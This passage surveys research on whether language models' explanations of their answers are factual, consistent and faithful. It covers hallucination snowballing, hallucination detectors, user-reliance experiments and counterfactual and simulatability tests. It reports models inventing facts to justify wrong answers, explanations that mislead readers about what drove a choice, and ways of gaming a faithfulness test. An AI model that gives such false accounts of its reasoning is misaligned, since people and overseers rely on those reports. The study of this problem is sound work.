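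An invented fact can also make an explanation look more complete. In one of Ye and Durrett's artificial questions, the context is that Sarah answers Amy, Amy is an engineer, Eric answers Kevin and Kevin is a pilot, and the question is who answers a pilot. The model's reply was "Sarah, because Amy is a pilot and Sarah answers Amy." The false statement about Amy's job fills what would otherwise be an obvious gap in the explanation, so a reader who doesn't look back at the context would probably call the explanation sufficient. Ratings of overall quality do little to catch such errors, since acceptability is only weakly related to factuality.

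### Testing for factuality and consistency

The question about the pilot comes from SYNTH, which Ye and Durrett built so that a program could check every explanation. Each context contains four pairs of sentences of the form "A answers B" and "B is a pilot". The names, verbs and professions are random, but each context uses only two verbs and two professions, in all four combinations. Exactly one pair fits the question, and the wording contains no other clues to which pair it is.

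The program judges an explanation by two rules:

- It is factual if both of its statements appear word for word in the context.
- It is consistent if its verb and profession match the question, its two statements are about the same person B, and the person it names as A is the answer.

The HotpotQA items are more natural and needed human judges. To make the set hard, Ye and Durrett chose 125 questions that a prompted GPT-3 had answered correctly and 125 that it had got wrong. They judged InstructGPT's explanations themselves. More than one of them judged factuality on 100 items, and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.85. They also judged the e-SNLI explanations, but only for consistency, because many of these rely on common knowledge that the input can neither confirm nor refute.

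The results below, in per cent, come from one set of prompt examples, so the accuracies differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

| Model and task | Order | Correct answers | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | Explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | Answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | Explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
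| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | Answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explanation first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Answer first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | Answer first | 62.0 | not judged | 98.8 |

When InstructGPT answered first on SYNTH, nearly all of its explanations supported its answer, but only about half were true to the context. The four SYNTH failures that Ye and Durrett show suggest how this happened. In each one, the model found a sentence with the right verb and changed the person's profession to fit the question. Two of the four pairs in a context have the right verb, so a model that ignored professions would be right half the time, close to InstructGPT's 54.8%.

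Ye and Durrett conclude that models' explanations tend to be more often consistent than factual. This fits the HotpotQA results and the answer-first results on SYNTH. But when InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 explained first on SYNTH, their explanations were more often factual than consistent. A model that explains before it answers can copy two true sentences that don't answer the question.

The factuality and consistency figures also depend on small details of the prompt. The explanations in the SYNTH examples normally give the profession first, as in "Amy is a pilot and Sarah answers Amy". Ye and Durrett also tried putting the profession second. When text-davinci-002 wrote its explanation before its answer, this change raised consistency from 85.2% to 100% but lowered factuality from 91.6% to 79.6%.

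### How an error reaches the answer

One of the HotpotQA items asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. The context contains four short paragraphs:

- Yōko Shōji is a manga artist, best known for "Seito Shokun!".
- The chapters of "Seito Shokun!" fill 24 *tankōbon* (collected volumes).
- The chapters of "Pedro Rubens!" fill 64.
- The chapters of "Mulder Scully!" fill 14.

The last two are distractors, made by changing the title and number in the real paragraph. InstructGPT explained first. It correctly identified the manga as "Seito Shokun!", then wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters, and answered 64. The expected answer is 24. (Strictly, the context gives the number of volumes and not of chapters, so even the expected answer rests on a loose reading.)

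In explain-then-predict, an error like this carries into the answer. Once the explanation contains "has 64 chapters", the obvious continuation of "The answer is" is 64. The correct number is still in the context, but using it would contradict the explanation. A consistency check can't catch this error because the explanation and the answer agree.

In predict-then-explain, a wrong answer leads the model to give a false reason. Zhang and colleagues call false claims *hallucination snowballing* when a model makes them to fit an earlier mistake and can separately identify them as false. Their questions encourage this because the model has to choose "Yes" or "No" in one step, although the problem needs several. ChatGPT answered only 39.87% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly.

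They then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false claim from each explanation, for example whether 10733 is divisible by 3. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of its false claims and GPT-4 87.03%, so these errors were mostly not due to missing knowledge. But all the claims in this test were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The figures don't show how well the models could tell their true claims from their false ones.

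Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering and greatly reduced their errors. They made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates were at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. But in about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, it had made a false claim that it could identify as false when asked separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that city E had three outgoing flights when it had two, then used the nonexistent flight in its next step. Some correct answers also followed invalid reasoning.

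Errors can also persist across a conversation. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. Checking a claim in a new session, without the text that led to it, is therefore safer.

### A false explanation as a warning

If wrong answers tend to come with false explanations, a false explanation is a reason to doubt the answer. Ye and Durrett report how often the explanation and answer were either both correct or both wrong, judging the explanation by whether it was factual. When InstructGPT wrote its explanation before its answer on HotpotQA, this was true for 80.0% of the items. Together with the other percentages, that figure gives the number of items in each group.

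| Explanation | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 152 | 47 |
| Not factual | 3 | 48 |

Only 3 of the 51 answers with a nonfactual explanation were right. A factual explanation is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since about a quarter of the answers with one were wrong. Inconsistent explanations also tended to come with wrong answers, but there were only 22 of them, so checking for consistency would have caught far fewer wrong answers than checking for factuality.

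On SYNTH, the connection between factual explanations and right answers is partly logical. If an explanation is consistent and both its statements are in the context, it must describe the one pair that fits the question, so the answer is right. Since 95.2% of InstructGPT's answer-first explanations were consistent, almost every wrong answer had to have a nonfactual explanation. When the model explained first, fewer explanations were consistent, and a nonfactual explanation was a less reliable sign of a wrong answer. About a third of the answers with nonfactual explanations were right in that setting.

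Ye and Durrett used this link to correct answers on SYNTH. InstructGPT gave its five most probable answers, each followed by an explanation, and a program chose the most probable answer whose explanation was factual. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The method works this well because a program can check SYNTH explanations perfectly, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

For the other two tasks they trained a *calibrator*, a small formula that adjusts the model's probabilities using an approximate factuality score:

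$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b).$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, $v$ is the factuality score, and $[p; v]$ is the list with $v$ added at the end. The numbers in $W$ and $b$ come from training on a few extra examples, which need labels but no human explanations. For the three e-SNLI labels, $W$ and $b$ contain only 15 numbers in total. Softmax turns the result into probabilities that sum to 1.

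On e-SNLI, InstructGPT's accuracy with answer-first explanations was 59.4%. A calibrator trained on 128 labelled examples raised it to 65.4% using the probabilities alone, and to 68.5% when it also used $v$, the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise. The explanations accounted for about three of the nine points gained. With 32 examples they added nothing (64.4% without $v$ and 64.2% with it). Because $v$ measures only word overlap, even the three points may not come from detecting false statements. The calibrator can give $v$ a different weight for each label, so it may have learned that explanations of one label share more words with the premise than explanations of another.

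On HotpotQA, the calibrator adjusts the model's confidence so that a system can decline the questions with the lowest confidence. The system is scored on its average accuracy as it answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those where confidence is highest. With explanation-first prompts, this score rose from 64.4 to 68.8 after the calibrator was trained on 64 examples.

### Why word overlap is a weak check

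The HotpotQA score also counts shared words. For each sentence $E$ of the explanation, it finds the context paragraph $P$ that contains the largest share of the sentence's words:

$$V(E) = \max_{P} \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}.$$

The score of the whole explanation is that of its lowest-scoring sentence, because one false sentence is enough to spoil it.

In the manga example, the opening sentence, "Yōko Shōji's most famous manga is 'Seito Shokun!'", scores 0.75 because six of its eight words appear in the paragraph about the artist, ignoring punctuation and the possessive. The table shows the scores for the false second sentence and for three alternatives.

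| Second sentence | Agrees with the context? | Words shared with the best paragraph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters. | No | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| "Seito Shokun!" has 24 chapters. | Yes, as the question intends | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Kodansha published the individual chapters of "Seito Shokun!" into 64 tankōbon. | No | 9 of 11 | 0.82 |
| Kodansha collected it in 24 volumes. | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

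The overlap score is higher for 24 than for 64 when nothing else changes, but only by one word. A false sentence that copies the wording of the context scores higher than the correct one, and a true paraphrase scores lowest. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that overlap is a weak signal and suggest using a model trained to judge entailment instead.

### Entailment models and detectors

Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, built a checker from entailment models. They first fine-tuned a model with about 3 billion parameters on 48 examples, then asked people to judge 350 of its explanations for each of four tasks. On every task, the model's answer was much more likely to be right if people found the explanation plausible.

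There were exceptions. One question asks where a man might be who needs to catch a flight but stays in something made for people to relax in. The model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is made for people to relax in. This is a plausible explanation of an answer the dataset marks wrong, since its label is "bed". (The label is hardly more convincing than the model's answer.)

To replace the human judges, Chen and colleagues turned each explanation into a natural language inference item. In a task where the model has to find the nonsensical sentence, the explanation "you can't drive a computer" becomes the premise and "i drove my computer to the gas station" the hypothesis. The explanation counts as supporting the model's choice if the averaged output of three ready-made entailment models indicates a contradiction. Chen and colleagues used the highest-scoring answers as extra training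 data. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points on the four tasks, but the smallest model got worse on ECQA.

For most of the tasks, this check tests whether the answer follows from the explanation, not whether the explanation is true. "'Seito Shokun!' has 64 chapters" entails the answer 64, so the manga explanation would probably pass. A checker has to compare the explanation with the context to catch the error.

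FaithLens, the detector that Si and colleagues built, makes that comparison. It is a model with 8 billion parameters that takes a document and a claim, decides whether the document supports the claim, and explains its verdict. Si and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote verdicts and explanations for existing training items. Si and colleagues discarded those with wrong verdicts, those whose explanation didn't make the correct verdict more probable, and those that did little to help with other kinds of item. They fine-tuned the detector on the rest.
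2. In further training, the detector earned a reward for a correct verdict, for the right format, and for an explanation that led an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict.

Across 12 test sets, FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that weights supported and unsupported claims equally. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model FaithLens was trained from, scored 56.3. Checking 1,200 items cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. A cheap detector can therefore detect unsupported claims about as well as a leading model of late 2025, though both still make a fair number of mistakes.

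People compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, with ties in the rest. But FaithLens's explanations deserve some caution because its reward has the leakage problem described in the previous section. An explanation that simply states the verdict could also lead Llama-3.1-8B to that verdict. FaithLens also needs a document, so it can't check general knowledge unless someone first finds a text that covers it.

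### Current models and the value of source text

Models have become much better at not guessing. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though the new version left out questions that had become too easy.

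The lowest hallucination rate in the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 4%, it gives only one or two wrong answers and mostly declines the other questions. But a model has less room to decline when it must give a reason for a given answer, so such a rate may not carry over to explanations.

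Errors about text that the model can see have also become rarer. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in environments where the correct state is always known. The leading models made almost no mistakes about information they observed directly, but they still made mistakes when they had to remember earlier observations or work out the consequences of an action. An error like the one about the manga, where the right number was a few lines away, is probably now uncommon.

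Not every kind of invention has declined. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often code-writing models mention software packages that don't exist. The rates for five recent models ranged from 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024.

Fan and colleagues set a harder test that is closer to explanation. They asked models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, followed up twice, and required citations for factual claims outside coding. An automatic judge looked up each cited source to check whether it existed and supported the claim. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. With search, the rates fell to 38.2% and 30.2%. Both models now have successors, so these figures are more useful for comparing kinds of error than as current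 rates.

On the research questions, search fixed the references far more thoroughly than the content.

| Model | Faulty reference, without and with search | Unsupported content, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 28.1% / 6.4% | 73.8% / 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% / 7.0% | 83.9% / 29.5% |

In one example, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the error. Part of the problem was that the models often couldn't open PDFs, so they found the right paper but couldn't read it. Search didn't help everywhere. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

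Finding a source therefore only partly solves the problem. The model also has to read the relevant passage, and a person or program has to check the explanation against it. This is much easier when the passage is short and already in the prompt, as in Ye and Durrett's tasks.

### Whether false explanations mislead people

Ye and Durrett warned that fluent explanations could deceive users into trusting wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. They answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses came from real systems. Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

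| Response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The increase for wrong answers was fairly small, at 4.6 points, but agreement was already high because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. When Theta was wrong, reading an explanation also raised participants' confidence in their final answers, from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Sources raised agreement with right answers but lowered it with wrong ones.

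Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Some of this gap may come from differences between the questions, because there were only three inconsistent explanations, each for a different question.

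Sources can help fully only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, participants who clicked on at least one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so.

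## Whether the explanation gives the model's own reasons

An explanation can be true, sufficient and short, yet be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a sign of this in GPT-3. Their prompts supplied the dataset's answer, which GPT-3 would have given on its own for only about half of the items. They compared the annotators' ratings for those items with the ratings for the rest, on the same -1 to 1 scale as before.

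| Quality | Commonsense, GPT-3 right | Commonsense, GPT-3 wrong | Inference, GPT-3 right | Inference, GPT-3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Support for the label | 0.7 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 0.1 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0.1 |

On commonsense questions, annotators accepted explanations equally often whether or not GPT-3 would have given the answer being explained. On inference, they slightly preferred explanations of answers it would not have given. As one would expect, explanations of those answers supported the label less often on commonsense questions. The support score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, which means the share of "yes" replies fell from about 85% to 65%.

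Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use. Their comparison doesn't strictly test faithfulness, because a label-conditioned explanation has no prediction to describe. It does show that GPT-3 could write an acceptable reason for an answer it had not produced itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues also suggest a milder interpretation, that GPT-3 had encoded facts supporting several options and the usual method of extracting its answer sometimes picked the wrong one.

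### Why human examples produce human reasons

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt contain reasons that people gave, so a model that continues the pattern will write what a person would probably write next. Nothing in the pattern refers to the model's own computation. Suppose a model labels the cooking item "entailment" only because both sentences contain "man" and a form of "cook". The examples in its prompt mention things like horses being outdoors, and none gives shared words as a reason, so the model will write about meat and kitchens rather than the shared words.

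Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, raise this concern about earlier tests of faithfulness, which used models that imitated human explanations. If people and models solve a task differently, imitation may reveal little about the model. But an imitated explanation can still be accurate. When a problem has only one sensible solution, a competent model will probably use it, and then the human reason is also the model's.

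An explanation can be faithful in two senses. It has *explanatory* faithfulness if it describes what determined the answer, and *causal* faithfulness if the answer depended on the explanation's text. Only an explanation written before the answer can be causally faithful. Predict-then-explain can still produce explanatory faithfulness, which the tests below measure.

### Inserting a word

A *counterfactual* test changes the input and checks whether the explanation accounts for what happens to the answer. Atanasova and colleagues introduced the version with inserted words in 2023, and Siegel and colleagues ran it as follows:

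1. The model answers an item and explains its answer.
2. A program inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb.
3. The model answers and explains the changed item in a new session, with the same solved examples in the prompt.
4. The program checks whether the answer changed.
5. It also checks whether the new explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it.

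In one item, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behaviour, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, answered "neutral" with certainty. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed its answer to "contradiction", to which it gave a probability of 97.2%. Its new explanation was that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them "exultantly enjoying the field trip". The model passes because the inserted word changed its answer and appears in its explanation.

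In another item, an older man sweeps the ground while somebody enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. With "greyish" inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" 93.8%. Its explanation was that the man is sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors". A human rater would probably accept this explanation, and the new answer matches the dataset's label. But the man was also sweeping the ground in the original version, which the model labelled "neutral". The only change was the word "greyish", which the explanation doesn't mention.

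### How to cheat the simple test

The original test's score is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the repeated text always contains the inserted word. Such an explanation doesn't show which words mattered.

To prevent this, the score has to take account of the insertions that made no difference. For each insertion, let $\mathcal{I}$ be 1 if it changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. Siegel and colleagues define the *phi-CCT* as the correlation between the two:

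$$\text{phi-CCT} = \mathrm{corr}(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{I}).$$

The name is short for "phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test", after the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no quantities. A model that repeats every input can get a perfect score on the simple test, but it can't score above zero on this one, because its explanations mention harmless words as often as important ones. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined if $\mathcal{E}$ never varies.) More generally, Siegel and colleagues prove that if mentions are statistically independent of impact, the expected score approaches zero as the sample grows.

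The phi-CCT simplifies an earlier test by the same researchers, the CCT, which measures how far the answer's probabilities moved instead of whether the top answer changed. For "exultantly", they moved 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide, while the phi-CCT needs only the text of the outputs. The phi-CCT still accounts for 92% of the variation in the CCT across models and prompts, compared with 9% for the simple test.

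### Why the score depends on the insertions

Two rates describe how a model's explanations treat inserted words. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of answer-changing insertions that they mention. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless insertions that they mention. If there are $k$ answer-changing insertions for every harmless one, then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(\text{TPR} \cdot k + \text{FPR})\,((1 - \text{TPR})\,k + 1 - \text{FPR})}}.$$

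Take a model with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3. With equal numbers of the two kinds of insertion, $k = 1$ and the score is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 1.1}} \approx 0.30.$$

With one answer-changing insertion for every twenty harmless ones, $k = 0.05$ and the score is

$$\frac{0.224 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.33 \times 0.72}} \approx 0.14.$$

The model explains itself the same way in both cases, but its score falls by more than half because there are more harmless insertions to mention. With 100 insertions of each kind, the explanations mention 60 important words and 30 harmless ones, so two mentions in three point to a word that mattered. With 100 important and 2,000 harmless insertions, they mention 60 important words and 600 harmless ones, so only one mention in eleven points to a word that mattered.

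Random insertions rarely change an answer, so real tests look like the second case or worse. On ComVE, where the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The model in the example would score about 0.08 there. Phi-CCT scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

The imbalance also raises the scores of short explanations. Suppose the same model, when asked to be brief, mentions 40% of the important words and 10% of the harmless ones. The difference between the rates is still 0.3, but with $k = 0.05$ the score rises from 0.14 to 0.20. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect in Qwen2.5-72B, whose concise explanations got higher correlation scores than its comprehensive ones.

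Their alternative, *F-AUROC*, uses the two rates directly and covers several explanation lengths. They ask the model for explanations that are "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" and "very comprehensive", and also give it a prompt with no length instruction. Each setting gives one point on a graph, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. They add the corners (0,0), for an explanation that mentions nothing, and (1,1), for one that mentions everything, then measure the area under the outer boundary of the points.

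For the two settings in the example, the points are (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), and the area is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{2} + \frac{0.2 \times (0.4 + 0.6)}{2} + \frac{0.7 \times (0.6 + 1)}{2} = 0.68.$$

F-AUROC doesn't include the ratio $k$, so rare impact no longer lowers the score. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5. No model can score below 0.5, so the score can't distinguish an uninformative explainer from one that mentions mostly the wrong words.

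### Results for 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested 34 pretrained models and 41 instruction-tuned ones from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. Another model filtered the insertions, keeping only the most natural 5%.

Larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and every measure of faithfulness rose with task accuracy. The relationship was strongest for F-AUROC. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the trend continues in current models.

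When asked for comprehensive explanations, the models mentioned more of the words that mattered but also more that didn't, so both rates rose. Asking for concise explanations lowered both. For a given model, changing the length mostly trades one kind of error for the other, and only the larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Someone auditing a model may accept many false mentions to miss fewer real causes, while an ordinary reader may prefer the opposite.

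These tasks are relatively easy cases for faithfulness because they rely on common sense, so an accurate model's reasons are likely to be ones people approve of. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its reasons, for instance when it can do well only by using information it was told to ignore.

The test also has technical limits. It inserts one adjective or adverb at a time, so it can't detect dependence on nouns or sentence structure. It can miss a reason when the input already contains another sufficient reason, because adding the second one doesn't change the answer. It checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so it misses synonyms and would count "greyish is irrelevant here" as a mention.

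### What human examples change

Unlike pretrained models, instruction-tuned models can produce coherent explanations without seeing example explanations. Siegel and colleagues therefore also compared how the instruction-tuned models did when the solved examples included human explanations and when they contained only questions and answers.

Human examples mainly changed how much the explanations mentioned. The human explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE are shorter than what instruction-tuned models write by default, and those in ECQA are longer. Pretrained models closely matched the length of the human explanations. Their true and false positive rates were lower than those of the instruction-tuned models on e-SNLI and ComVE, and higher on ECQA. Instruction-tuned models given human examples fell in between.

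Neither pretrained nor instruction-tuned models consistently scored higher on the phi-CCT. Pretrained models scored highest on e-SNLI, and instruction-tuned models scored highest on ECQA. At a given size, the two kinds of model often had the same trade-off between the two rates, but their explanations differed in length.

Results on these tasks gave little support to the concern that imitation produces unfaithful explanations, but that may be because the human's reason and the model's reason are the same on these tasks. Siegel and colleagues propose a better test but haven't run it. It would use tasks with several plausible routes to the answer and insertions that affect only some of those routes.

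### Predicting what the model will do next

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps somebody predict the model's answers to related questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues used this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. They paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, except for the moral dilemmas in one dataset, which needed a different method. This gave 7,000 pairs.

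A second model, the predictor, saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the related question. It predicted the tested model's next answer once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy averaged over five predictors rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or an NSG of 34.7%.

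The scores ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. They rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, less than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%. The link with size was weaker than it was for the word insertions, and Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering above a modest level of ability.

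Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the tested model to change its answer too often. When it had kept its answer, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and the explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. Better predictors also gained less, with Gemini 3 Flash improving by 4.8 points and Qwen3-32B by 11.9.

Explanations helped on average, but for 5.8% to 15.1% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

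Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading", although some of the predictors might also have been wrong without them. On the moral dilemmas, the average NSG was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was -30.4%, which means its explanations made predictions worse. But there was no general sign that models were hiding social bias. In the income prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

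### How much only the model could know

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor by describing how the features relate to the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
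|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still had a small advantage.

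Explanations from models that had no access to the tested model's workings provided about nine tenths of the gain (second column). So most of what helped the predictor was general information about the task, or reasons that the models share. Only the remaining tenth is evidence that a model reports something about itself that another model couldn't work out.

### Explanations compared with measured influence

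A *feature attribution* method ranks parts of the input by how much altering them changes the model's output, without asking the model for its reasons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, Hong and Roth turned such rankings into sentences and compared them with the models' explanations of their own answers. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

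| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
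| Most influential word, in a template | -0.3 | -1.1 | 0.6 |

The models' reasoning helped most in predicting their answers, but the explanations they wrote after answering helped much less than a template that quoted the most influential sentence. GPT-4o-mini's more fluent versions of the measured evidence were nearly useless, so fluency contributed little. Reasoning also helped most when DeepSeek-R1, rather than GPT-5-mini, predicted Llama-3-8B's answers.

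As in the previous study, much of the gain was not specific to the model. Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24.0 points for its own answers and an average of 18.2 for the other two models' answers. One possible reason appears in a printed example, where the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had already written in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention that office. GPT-5-mini could use this to predict that the model would decline to answer, without learning anything about how the model works.

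Mayne and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen 3 models, whose private reasoning helped predictors less than the explanation shown to the user. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanation 135, so the useful part of the reasoning may have been hard to find. The examples of reasoning that Hong and Roth print are only one or two sentences long, so length might explain why the results differ.

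### The case against the existing tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. They call self-explanations "questionably faithful" and add that existing tests are unsuitable for determining whether they are faithful, for three reasons.

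The first objection is randomness, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. This seems the easiest to address. Siegel and colleagues avoided it by using greedy decoding, and Mayne and colleagues measured its effect by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual NSG was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore limits the scores but doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

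Their second reason is that tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer. This is a more serious problem for word insertion. Inserting "greyish" changed the answer about the man sweeping the ground, but perhaps any extra word in that position would have done the same. If so, it would be odd to expect the explanation to mention "greyish", because the colour didn't cause the change. Inserting several other irrelevant words in the same place would help to show whether the particular word mattered.

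The third concerns tests that remove or change parts of the input. A model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows, and unnatural text may make it refuse or behave strangely. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids the unnatural text. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that ignoring the input can be evidence of unfaithfulness. If an explanation cites a feature as a reason but removing that feature doesn't change the answer, the explanation was probably wrong.

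The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave prediction tests out of their critique, and Mayne and colleagues accept that unfaithful explanations are widespread. The remaining dispute is whether better prediction is evidence of faithfulness at all. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes such tests as measuring an explanation's usefulness rather than its internal faithfulness. Explanations written by other models support this distinction, because they were useful for prediction without being reports of the predicted model's internal reasoning.

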